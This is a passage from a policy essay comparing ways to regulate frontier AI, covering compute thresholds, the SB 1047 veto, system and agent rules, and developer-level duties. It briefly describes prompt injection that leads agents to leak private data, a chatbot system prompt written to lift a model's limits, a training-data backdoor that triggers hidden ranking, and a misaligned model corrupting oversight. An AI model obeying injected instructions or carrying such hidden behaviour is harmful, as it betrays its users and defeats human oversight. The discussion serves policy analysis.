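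"Reasonable care" is a familiar standard in American negligence law, and it does not require a company to prevent all harm. To judge whether a developer had met it, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. That last comparison could have made the standard lenient if the whole industry was careless, although under the bill none of these factors was conclusive.

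SB 1047 would also have tied the maximum civil penalty to the cost of the model's training compute. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for later violations. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for damages or an order to stop the violation.

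In the invented case, Company A trained its model M with 3×10^26 operations. Suppose the training cost $150 million at market prices. SB 1047 would have covered M regardless of A's modest revenue of $200 million. A's maximum civil penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Company B, which built a hiring tool on M, would have had no duties as a developer because it didn't train a model.

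### Duties on the owners of the computers

SB 1047 also placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. These applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", a set of machines linked by a very fast network that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because chips rarely reach their theoretical maximum.

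When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It would have had to keep the records for seven years and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

These rules gave the state a second source of information. A developer might not report a large training run, or might understate its size, but the run would be hard to hide from the company supplying the chips. Toner and Fist had suggested identity checks of this kind as a light duty for computing providers. They also warned that heavy duties could push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which are harder to monitor. SB 1047's rules look fairly light by this standard, apart from the shutdown requirement.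 The penalty for a cluster operator's first violation was at most $50,000.

### The veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that a law on only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a system, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large one. He worried that the bill would hinder innovation, and he wanted a framework based on evidence of how AI systems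 and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but accepted much of the case for regulating frontier AI. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that the state should adopt safety protocols, and that it might need to act alone if Congress did not. A year later he signed SB 53, a frontier AI law.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, answered that voluntary commitments from companies are unenforceable. In a statement from his office, he also complained that Governor Newsom had criticised the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. But the two criticisms are compatible. If compute is a poor guide to danger, a compute threshold will miss some dangerous small models and also burden the developers of some harmless large ones. Newsom's concern for innovation is harder to reconcile with his concern about small models, since a law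 that covered small models would probably burden many more companies.

Newsom did not mention that the state could have updated the compute threshold every year, though this power would have answered only part of his objection. The agency could have lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, but a small model that cost $5 million to train would still have fallen below the $100 million cost threshold. Legislators would have had to amend the statute to cover it.

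### Does more compute mean more danger?

Ball and Ramakrishnan write that no finding in the machine learning literature connects 10^26 operations with catastrophic risk. Most of the bill's supporters saw the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Caputo notes that it also appeared in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, along with a figure of 10^20 for data centres.

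Ball and Ramakrishnan's main counterexample is o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. It did much better than other leading models in mathematics and coding. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that could outperform many frontier models in both fields. People dispute whether SB 1047 would have covered o1, but the bill almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini. OpenAI released o1-mini and a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, seventeen days before the veto, though Ball and Ramakrishnan place the releases shortly after it. The problem was therefore already visible when Newsom made his decision.

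Training compute can therefore be a poor guide to performance in mathematics and coding. This example doesn't show that o1-mini could have caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and Ball and Ramakrishnan claim only that models of this kind may have "somewhat dangerous capabilities". Still, coding skill matters for cyberattacks, and a few months later a newer small model, o3-mini, matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding.

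Reasoning models also weaken the proxy because they usually do better with more time to work on a question, which takes more inference compute, the computing used to run a model after training. The same model may fail at a task with one minute of computing and succeed with an hour. A developer can also run hundreds of copies of a small model in parallel, each on part of a larger task. A threshold on training compute doesn't count this extra computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought in 2025 that inference compute and reasoning techniques would probably contribute as much to frontier abilities as training compute, at least for a while.

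The problem seems to have continued with OpenAI's later models. The research organisation Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model. If that is right, ranking the two by training compute would put the newer and generally more capable model second. GPT-5 may still have crossed every legal threshold, since a threshold only has to place a model on the correct side of a line. But small differences in compute seem to be a poor guide to which model needs closer attention.

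Caputo worried more broadly that if scale stopped driving progress, many more companies might be able to build frontier models, and regulators would lose the short list of large training runs that made their work manageable. In early 2025, news reports suggested that several companies were disappointed with their latest large runs of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One estimate put the world's stock of usable text at about 300 trillion tokens, when leading models used around 15 trillion.

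The limited evidence suggests that training runs are still growing. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. Caputo's concern about new sources of ability still holds, but large runs remain common enough for a compute threshold to cover many models.

The proxy is hard to test further because developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute. For an open model, an outsider can estimate it with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, so if it was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, it used roughly 3.6×10^25 FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives an Austrian regulator's estimate of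 3.8×10^25. For the leading closed models of 2026, the public has neither official totals nor good independent estimates. Regulators may know more, since the AI Act lets them ask, but outside researchers can't easily check whether the most dangerous models are also the ones with the most compute.

### What counts as training compute

Even if training compute is a good proxy, a threshold needs a rule for counting it. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, people generally assumed that pre-training used about 99% of a model's training compute and that post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used the rest. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put the post-training share at 10% to 20%, and that many expected it to grow.

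A larger post-training share of compute would matter even if everyone agreed on the threshold. A model with 9×10^25 operations of pre-training is below a 10^26 threshold if the law counts only pre-training. If post-training makes up 15% of the total and the law counts it too, the total is about 1.06×10^26 and the law covers the model. SB 1047 referred to the computing power used to train a model and did not say whether a developer's own later reinforcement learning counted. SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines both include later stages.

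Including them fixes the count, but two models with the same total can still have very different abilities, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a model far more than one spent on pre-training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other puzzles. Should a developer count the compute used to generate artificial training data? If a run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, does the lost compute count? If a model keeps learning after release, does all its use count as training? They also imagine a company using a covered model to find a more efficient design, then using that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. It isn't obvious whether the law should cover the second model because its design came from a covered one.

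Legislators can answer these questions, and the European Commission's guidelines already settle some of them. But different states may answer them differently, so that the law covers a model in one state and not in another. Developers would also have a reason to choose the counting method that gives the lowest total. Toner and Fist compare this with American bank customers who split large payments to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold.

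### A threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms, because a threshold doesn't have to identify dangerous models by itself. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model crossed the threshold would have had to test it, take precautions and submit to audits, but the model would still have been lawful. If the model turned out to be harmless, the developer would have paid for some unnecessary work, but that work would probably have cost little compared with a training run of more than $100 million.

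Ball and Ramakrishnan, though critics, lend this reply some support. They accept that laws often use proxies and say that nobody has devised a better model-based trigger than compute. A law could refer directly to dangerous abilities, but these are hardest to measure during training, when a warning would be most useful. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. A compute trigger avoids this problem because developers need to know how much compute a run will use anyway to plan it.

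Tests can show that a model caught by a compute threshold is harmless, but if the threshold misses a dangerous model, no one has a duty to test it. Under SB 1047, even a developer with one covered model would have had no duty to test a separate, smaller model.

Updating the threshold helps when models in general come to exceed it. Toner and Fist thought a regulator would obviously need the power to do this, and SB 1047 required the state agency to consider how much compute had been used to train models that were reasonably likely to cause critical harm. But if compute only weakly predicts ability, changing the threshold won't fix that. If one small model trained with 10^24 operations proved dangerous, lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover it along with many harmless models.

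Designation deals with this case better because the European Commission can single out one model below 10^25 FLOP, a power with no equivalent in SB 1047. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed the scientific panel that can alert it to such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

Designation also loses much of the advance warning, because the regulator has to hear about the model and learn enough to judge it, which will often be possible only after training or release. Caputo suspects that European regulators have implicitly relied on being able to watch a small group of well-known companies, and that this would stop working if many more companies built frontier models. The enforcement record so far fits his description. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, reports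 requests for information about incidents in which models breached containment, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, which regulators could have identified without a compute threshold.

Training compute therefore seems a good basis for requiring early notice and testing of the largest runs, but not for assuming that everything else is safe. A law that uses a compute threshold also needs some other way to cover small models, which SB 1047 lacked.

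### The dispute over the EU's 10^25 line

The European threshold has faced the opposite complaint, that it covers too many models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that, in July 2025, France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who often warns about the technology's risks, also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief national governments on the question that September.

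By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi described it as outdated because it reflected the technology of about two and a half years earlier. The Commission had a reason to hesitate, since companies plan training runs well in advance and frequent changes to the threshold make the law harder to follow.

Whether 10^25 is out of date depends partly on the threshold's purpose. Toner and Fist note that "frontier AI" can mean either the most capable current models or all models above some level of risk. If the law is meant to cover the most capable models, the threshold should rise as models improve, and 10^25 looks too low when tens of models exceed it. The case for raising it is much weaker if the law is meant to address danger. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2024 does not become safer because a better model exists in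 2026, though society may have improved its defences in the meantime.

The AI Act leans towards regulating the most advanced models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with them. That favours raising the compute threshold. But the term "systemic risk" also suggests a concern with danger itself, and a regulator that took this concern seriously would want evidence about what models just above 10^25 FLOP can do before releasing their providers from the heavier duties. Helping European companies is a separate reason to raise the threshold and has no bearing on how risky the models are.

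Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would not affect Company A's model M, at 3×10^26 FLOP. It would remove the presumption for a model like Llama 3 405B, although the Commission could still designate such a model individually.

The Commission has looked into alternatives to the current compute threshold. In October 2025, it presented six outside studies, including ones on compute thresholds, identifying high-impact capabilities and using a model's reach as a sign of systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). The threshold did not change soon afterwards. The amending law of July 2026 left the existing duties on general-purpose models in force, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. When the scientific panel met in November 2026 to plan its first work, the topics the European Commission listed included evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control,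 but not the threshold. This is only weak evidence about the Commission's plans, since officials could be preparing a revision elsewhere.

The European Commission has had the power to change the EU's compute threshold since 2024, and both governments and experts have asked it to do so, but there is no sign that it has. This also bears on the claim that legislators can safely set a number now because regulators can update it later. SB 1047's annual deadline might have led to faster updates, but if the agency had missed its first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in place until it acted.

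### What has happened to each threshold

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and SB 1047's thresholds never took effect. The later state laws kept the 10^26 figure but dropped SB 1047's test of training cost.

| Threshold | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 |
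| 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | In force; no revision announced as far as public accounts show |
| 10^23 FLOP | European Commission guidelines, sign of a general-purpose model | In use since July 2025; not binding on providers |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
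| 10^26 operations | New York's amended RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

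## The case for regulating the system and its use

A file of model weights has no effect until someone builds it into a working system. Supporters of system-based regulation would therefore attach legal duties to that system and vary them according to its purpose and what it can access.

### Why a law might start with the system

Sun and colleagues propose definitions under which only a system can receive input from its surroundings and act on them. If that is right, a model can hurt someone only through a system, even if that system is just a simple program on a criminal's laptop.

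The same weights can also be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Suppose a tutoring app uses Company A's model M and can only show text to a pupil. If M makes a mistake, the pupil may get a date wrong. If a hospital connects M to its prescription software and lets it change doses without asking a doctor, a similar mistake could kill a patient, although M's weights and training compute are the same. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he complained that the bill took no account of whether a company deployed its system in a high-risk setting.

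Some dangers appear only when a system combines several parts. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a capable agent that has no dangerous, non-public data about biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some. Each might look acceptable by itself, but a system that let the agent consult the weaker model could be dangerous. They also describe prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions on a web page to trick an AI agent into revealing its user's private information. This attack depends on the agent's access to the web and to private data, and it can do a lot of damage even if the model isn't capable of anything catastrophic. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that safety is often best understood as a property of the systems and processes around a model, though they use this to argue for regulating companies.

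Much product safety law already works this way. A regulator that assesses an insulin pump generally looks at the whole pump, including its software, and doesn't approve the chip inside it for every possible purpose. The EU built on this approach when it classed AI used in medical devices and other regulated products as high-risk. One practical advantage is that a medical regulator already knows what a wrong dose does to a patient.

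But product law may not cover software without a physical form. China's Supreme People's Court took this view in judicial guidance of 7 September 2026, according to Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026). Under the guidance, product liability covers robots and autonomous vehicles but not AI services such as chatbots. A company that provides those services is normally liable only if it was at fault. To decide this, courts consider the setting in which the company deployed the AI, how autonomous the AI was, the risks the company could foresee and the precautions it took. Courts therefore still examine the system, but outside product law.

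### One model, two scores

In September 2026, a test of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra showed unusually clearly how much the software around a model matters. The test, ARC-AGI-3, uses unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so a score of 50% doesn't simply mean that the player won half the games.

A model can't play these games without a harness, which is scaffolding software that connects a model to a test. The harness describes the state of the game to the model, passes the model's move back to the game, and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

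ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

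| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different effort levels, but the gap is almost as large when both use maximum effort. At that level, the adapter run also cost less, about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

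ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair figure for comparing companies, because every model faces the same interface. Many people compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that these were different tests and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on 7.8%.

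OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why memory matters so much in these games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI's researchers retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize later found a gap in the same direction in its own runs with Astra.

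A compute threshold can't reflect a difference like this, because Astra's training compute was the same in every run. A regulator who relied on the lower score could badly underestimate what a customer would get from the product.

Someone who prefers to regulate models can fairly reply that the adapter gave Astra no new knowledge. It let the model use its memory roughly as OpenAI had trained its models to, so the ability was arguably already in the weights, and tests with the Standard harness missed part of it. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, so a high score is weak evidence of danger. The results support the narrower point that nobody can measure what a model can do without choosing a system to measure it in. Developers testing for dangerous abilities therefore need to try good scaffolding, and a law about models would need to require this.

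### AlienChat, ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview

Courts and regulators have already had to choose between the model and the system, sometimes without using those words. Sun and colleagues discuss three such disputes.

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app launched in 2023. Its two developers hadn't trained a language model but connected the app to foreign ones. They wrote system prompts that included the phrase "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law", according to Zhang's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (2026). They checked the backgrounds of the app's characters but did not properly review the conversations. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) also reports that the app ranked popular characters and gave virtual money to the users whose characters attracted the most interaction.

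Police arrested the developers in April 2024, when the app had 116,000 registered users. Experts examined 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, about 29%, as obscene. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports that one developer's lawyer blamed the model. The lawyer said that foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies, and that his client had edited the prompt only to make the chatbot more intelligent and emotionally responsive. He also asked for experiments to see whether the same prompts would necessarily produce pornographic content. The request was sensible, because the case against the developers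 would have been weaker if the models had behaved in much the same way with an ordinary prompt, though the developers would still have chosen to sell the result.

The appeal court upheld both sentences on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026) reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判* that the court changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material. Prosecutors had charged the developers only with dissemination, so the authorities disagreed throughout about whether they had created the content or passed it on. Early reports of the appeal gave the verdict without the court's reasons, and it isn't clear how much weight the judges gave to the technical evidence.

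The Chinese authorities acted on the system by punishing the people who had built it, and the app closed. The case did not affect the foreign models, and another company could connect to them with a similar prompt. Still, the result seems reasonable given the first court's finding that the developers had deliberately written instructions to get around the models' limits. Sun and colleagues reach the same conclusion under their definitions. A system prompt also uses no training compute, so the change would not have triggered any compute threshold.

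In 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted the ChatGPT service in the country, although its objections were largely about the model. It found that OpenAI lacked an adequate legal basis for the personal data it had used in training. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data. Sun and colleagues also report a later fine of €15 million.

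The restriction did not change the weights of GPT-3.5, which had been trained partly on the disputed data. OpenAI did not say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from its earlier training. The authority may have had no good alternative, since it can be impossible to remove one person's data from trained weights. OpenAI at least controlled both the model and the service. If another company had built ChatGPT on OpenAI's model, the order would have applied to a company that couldn't retrain the model.

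The third dispute concerned Clearview AI, an American company that sells a search engine for faces. Its algorithm turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers called a faceprint, and its database holds faceprints from photographs collected from public websites. By 2024, the database covered more than 50 billion images. To identify a stranger, the system converts a new photograph into a faceprint and looks for the closest match.

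Clearview argued that the algorithm and the database were separate, which would make the algorithm a neutral tool. Its 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, also treated the two separately. Clearview had to stop giving most private organisations in the United States access to the database, and could not give access to anyone in Illinois for five years. The settlement did not affect the trained algorithm, so the company could still sell it without the faceprints. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia objected to the whole process, from the collection of photographs to the faceprints, and Clearview could no longer operate there.

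Sun and colleagues attribute these different outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is weak evidence about definitions. The American settlement makes sense if the main worry is that strangers can identify people, because the algorithm can't identify anyone without faces to search. It gives less protection against a buyer with its own large collection of photographs, who could rebuild much of the product.

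### What the system's owner cannot fix

Acting on the system works well when the harm depends on a part that someone can change, such as AlienChat's prompt or Clearview's database, but much less well when training has built the problem into the model's weights.

Suppose Company B built a hiring tool on Company A's model, M, and someone had planted malicious text in M's training data. M behaves normally until it meets a certain phrase, then ranks applicants by a hidden rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan list attacks of this kind among the risks of widely used models. B could test the tool on thousands of ordinary applications and find nothing wrong. Even if B found the fault, it would have to switch to another model or wait for A to repair M.

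Legislators also can't list every important use in advance. A general-purpose model may make new kinds of scientific, commercial or military activity possible, and a list will reflect the uses people already know about. The EU's list of high-risk uses already has this gap, as the software-writing agent showed. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that detailed rules on use can turn today's assumptions about business into law and block better ways of working.

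Their most practical objection is the number of firms that would be regulated. Texas legislators seriously considered HB 1709 until mid-March 2025. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs, or to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare. At least a dozen other states have seen proposals with the same basic framework.

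The bill defined "decision" broadly enough to include many of the small choices that lead to a final one. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that determined who saw the advertisement, and even its own use of a chatbot to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan give these examples for a small business, although they also write that the bill exempted small businesses as users. The examples fit a medium-sized company better, though they acknowledge that a court might still have rejected such a reading as absurd.

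Some of this burden came from poor drafting. A narrower bill could have covered only systems that make or largely determine the final decision. But that bill would still have applied to many banks, insurers, hospitals and employers, while SB 1047's developer duties would have applied to a handful of AI companies. Many of these organizations would have had to answer technical questions about models they hadn't built and that even AI researchers struggle to explain. Some might reasonably have decided not to use AI at all.

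### Regulating abilities and permissions

The objection about unforeseen uses is strongest against laws that depend on a list of purposes. A law can also regulate a system by what it can do and what its owner allows it to do. For example, it could require extra safeguards for any system that can spend large sums, run code on other people's computers or operate laboratory equipment without a person's approval. Legislators wouldn't need to predict whether someone would use the system for accounting or chemistry.

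Suppose B's hiring tool only ranks applicants for a recruiter, and B then lets it reject people and email them without review. The weights, training compute and purpose are unchanged, but the tool now has much more power over applicants. Both versions would fall in the same tier under a law based only on purpose, while a law based on permissions could require more of the second.

Permissions are also fairly easy to check, because someone has to give an agent a password, a payment card or access to a server, and this usually leaves a record. A law of this kind could exempt most simple chatbots, so fewer firms would have heavy duties. Tight permissions can limit the damage a deceptive model does if the system can't get around them, though they can't repair the model itself. They help less when the harm comes from words alone, such as when a chatbot manipulates a vulnerable user.

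Abilities are harder to regulate because someone has to test for them, and the results can depend heavily on the harness, as Astra's scores show. A law would have to specify the testing conditions, and many smaller companies couldn't run the tests themselves.

A system's abilities can also change while it runs. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code in an isolated environment. For one maze game, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the movements of patrols. It built this extra scaffolding during the game, so an inspection done only beforehand would not have covered it. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and it saw no evidence that Astra tried to escape the isolated environment.

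### Registering agents

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and others have proposed registering autonomous agents separately from models. Thousands of companies could build agents on Company A's model, M, and a regulator could not tell from M's entry in a register who ran each agent or what it could access.

An agent's registration might name the company responsible for it, the model inside it, its tools, and the actions it may take without approval. If the agent caused harm, the regulator would know whom to contact and who could switch it off. Registration would also suit agents with unforeseen purposes, because the company would not have to fit them into a list of uses. It would be much less work than an impact assessment for every decision, but it would do little to prevent harm unless the law added other requirements.

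The hardest part of registering agents may be deciding what counts as one agent. A company can start a thousand copies in a few seconds, change their tools, and shut them down an hour later. A register with an entry for every copy would quickly become unmanageable, but a single entry for the whole product could hide large differences in permissions and would give little information about how groups of agents behave together.

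Some operators would also ignore the law. Banks and online shops could make this harder by refusing to deal with unregistered agents, much as banks already refuse customers who won't identify themselves. That would give honest companies a reason to register, but it wouldn't stop someone from downloading a model's weights and running an unregistered agent that doesn't need a bank account.

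## The case for regulating the developer

Registers and limits on permissions apply to systems that already exist. A lot can go wrong earlier, inside the company that trains the models, and some of it has little to do with any particular model or product. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore argue that frontier AI laws should mainly cover the large companies that develop the technology. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, the law applies to a company because of facts about the company itself, and the company's duties cover its risky activities as a whole.

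They describe the argument as exploratory and accept that rules on models and uses have some role. They also leave aside narrow AI, such as software that only processes insurance claims.

### Risks outside any model

A developer might discover a much cheaper way to train powerful models but guard it badly, allowing a foreign government to steal it. The developer's own models may have passed every safety test, and a law about how it handles those models would not have required it to protect the method. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of knowledge an algorithmic secret. Legislators would struggle to list the secrets that need protection, because they would have to describe techniques before anyone has invented them. A rival might also learn what to look for from a precise description.

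A developer might also fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems it relies on for safety. Or its executives might quietly remove an internal safeguard against such failures.

The security duties in SB 1047 and the EU's Article 55 address part of this. But they protect particular models, so they may not cover a training method that could produce many future models.

Risks can also come from several models together. In the earlier example, a capable agent consults a weaker model with dangerous biological data. Whether the two models connect depends on the developer's security and its rules for internal use, and the weaker model may be below every legal threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. The danger would depend on the trading strategy, the staff and other software as well as the model.

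One failure can also spread through a company. If a developer uses a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend) to build new models and monitor the company's cybersecurity, the misalignment could affect both the new models and the checks that should catch it. A regulator who examined each model separately might miss the common cause.

These cases are hypothetical, so they show what a model-based law could miss, but not how often that would matter. The argument for regulating the developer gets stronger as companies hand more of their own research and security work to AI.

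### Banks and medicines

American law often regulates the company rather than each product when products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is finance, where a bank's duties can depend on its size. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. Drug regulation, by contrast, starts with the product, so a company needs approval for each medicine.

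They explain the difference by asking whether a product can become more dangerous after the company has sold it. A savings account is safe only while the bank manages its money well, so a failure inside the bank can suddenly make the account risky. What a drug manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory usually can't make that pill more dangerous. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, which gives regulators time to study each product.

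A chatbot is more like the bank account in this respect. Its developer can change the model, weaken a filter or cut the team that watches for attacks while customers keep using the same website. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because a widely used system needs continuous monitoring. They imagine a system used by hundreds of millions of people and involved in billions of dollars of commerce a day. A successful attack on it could disrupt many businesses at once.

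The comparison works less well for a model with public weights, because the developer can't alter copies that people have already downloaded, just as a drug company can't alter pills it has already sold. A check before release matters more for these models. Drug regulators also inspect factories, so even a system built around product approval includes some supervision of companies.

### Reporting without defining a "new model"

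A law that requires a safety report for every new model has to define "new". Developers fine-tune models, combine them and add scaffolding, often in small steps. They would have to write reports constantly if every change counted, but if only large changes did, a regulator would need to know in advance which technical changes will be dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the company report at regular intervals instead. It would disclose the tests it had used and any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models and systems it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase ability or the risk of severe harm, whether or not it called the result a new model.

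They apply the same idea to a model spec, a document that sets out how a model should behave. The law could require every publicly available model to have an up-to-date spec and let the company decide whether to write one spec for all its models or several.

This replaces one problem of definition with a smaller one, since someone still has to decide what counts as a "major" decision or a "substantial" gain. A company in a hurry to release a product will tend to set these thresholds high. The regular reports limit the damage, because a change the company wrongly treated as minor should still appear in the next one. But if reports came every six months, the public could use a dangerous system for most of that time before the regulator heard of it.

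### The $1 billion trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Spending counts only if it goes towards models trained on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human thinking. The wording is illustrative, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power.

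They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. The number of models above 10^26 operations will probably rise quickly. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado writes that Grok 3 was the first to pass that level, in February 2025. She cites projections by the research organisation Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the same few companies made most of them, a law based on company spending would still cover few companies.

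A dollar threshold can also go out of date. If the whole industry spends more each year, companies well behind the leaders will eventually pass $1 billion. But legislators can follow company budgets more easily than training methods, and raising a spending threshold takes less technical knowledge than deciding how to count reinforcement learning.

The trigger also covers small models from large companies. A company above the limit would have duties for a model like o1-mini, which SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered.

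### Company-wide duties with a model trigger

Some of the reasons for company-wide duties don't require a company-based trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan separate a law's trigger from its substance. A law could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, and require it to protect its algorithmic secrets, vet its staff and report on all its models.

Such a hybrid would bring many of the benefits they want, including oversight of internal governance, but it would keep the weaknesses of using compute as the trigger. They call it a sensible intermediate step towards a law with a company-based trigger.

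The choice of trigger also doesn't determine how strict the law should be. The lightest duties Ball and Ramakrishnan describe are to disclose risky activities and newly discovered abilities. A stricter law might require a written plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest option they mention is oversight like that of nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspections. They don't choose among these options, partly because they may disagree about them.

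This makes the proposal easier to accept but harder to assess. Disclosure alone would probably not prevent some of the dangers it describes, such as the theft of a training method.

### Splitting the company

A company could evade a $1 billion annual spending limit by dividing its research among subsidiaries. One that spends $1.2 billion a year, for example, could have three subsidiaries spend $400 million each.

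Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that other areas of law already deal with this. Banking rules use common-control tests to treat companies as a group when one controls the others. Under the integrated enterprise test in labour law, several firms can count as a single employer. Courts can ignore the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners have abused it (known as piercing the corporate veil), and bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies. Attempts at evasion should also be unusually visible in AI, because few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier.

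Veil piercing is a good answer to the use of subsidiaries, but it is an exceptional remedy that usually comes after a long dispute, and a regulator needs to know at the start of the year who is covered. The statute should therefore include its own rule for adding up a group's spending. The sample wording refers only to "an individual or entity" and has no such rule, but one would be easy to add. SB 53 already counts the revenue of a company's whole group.

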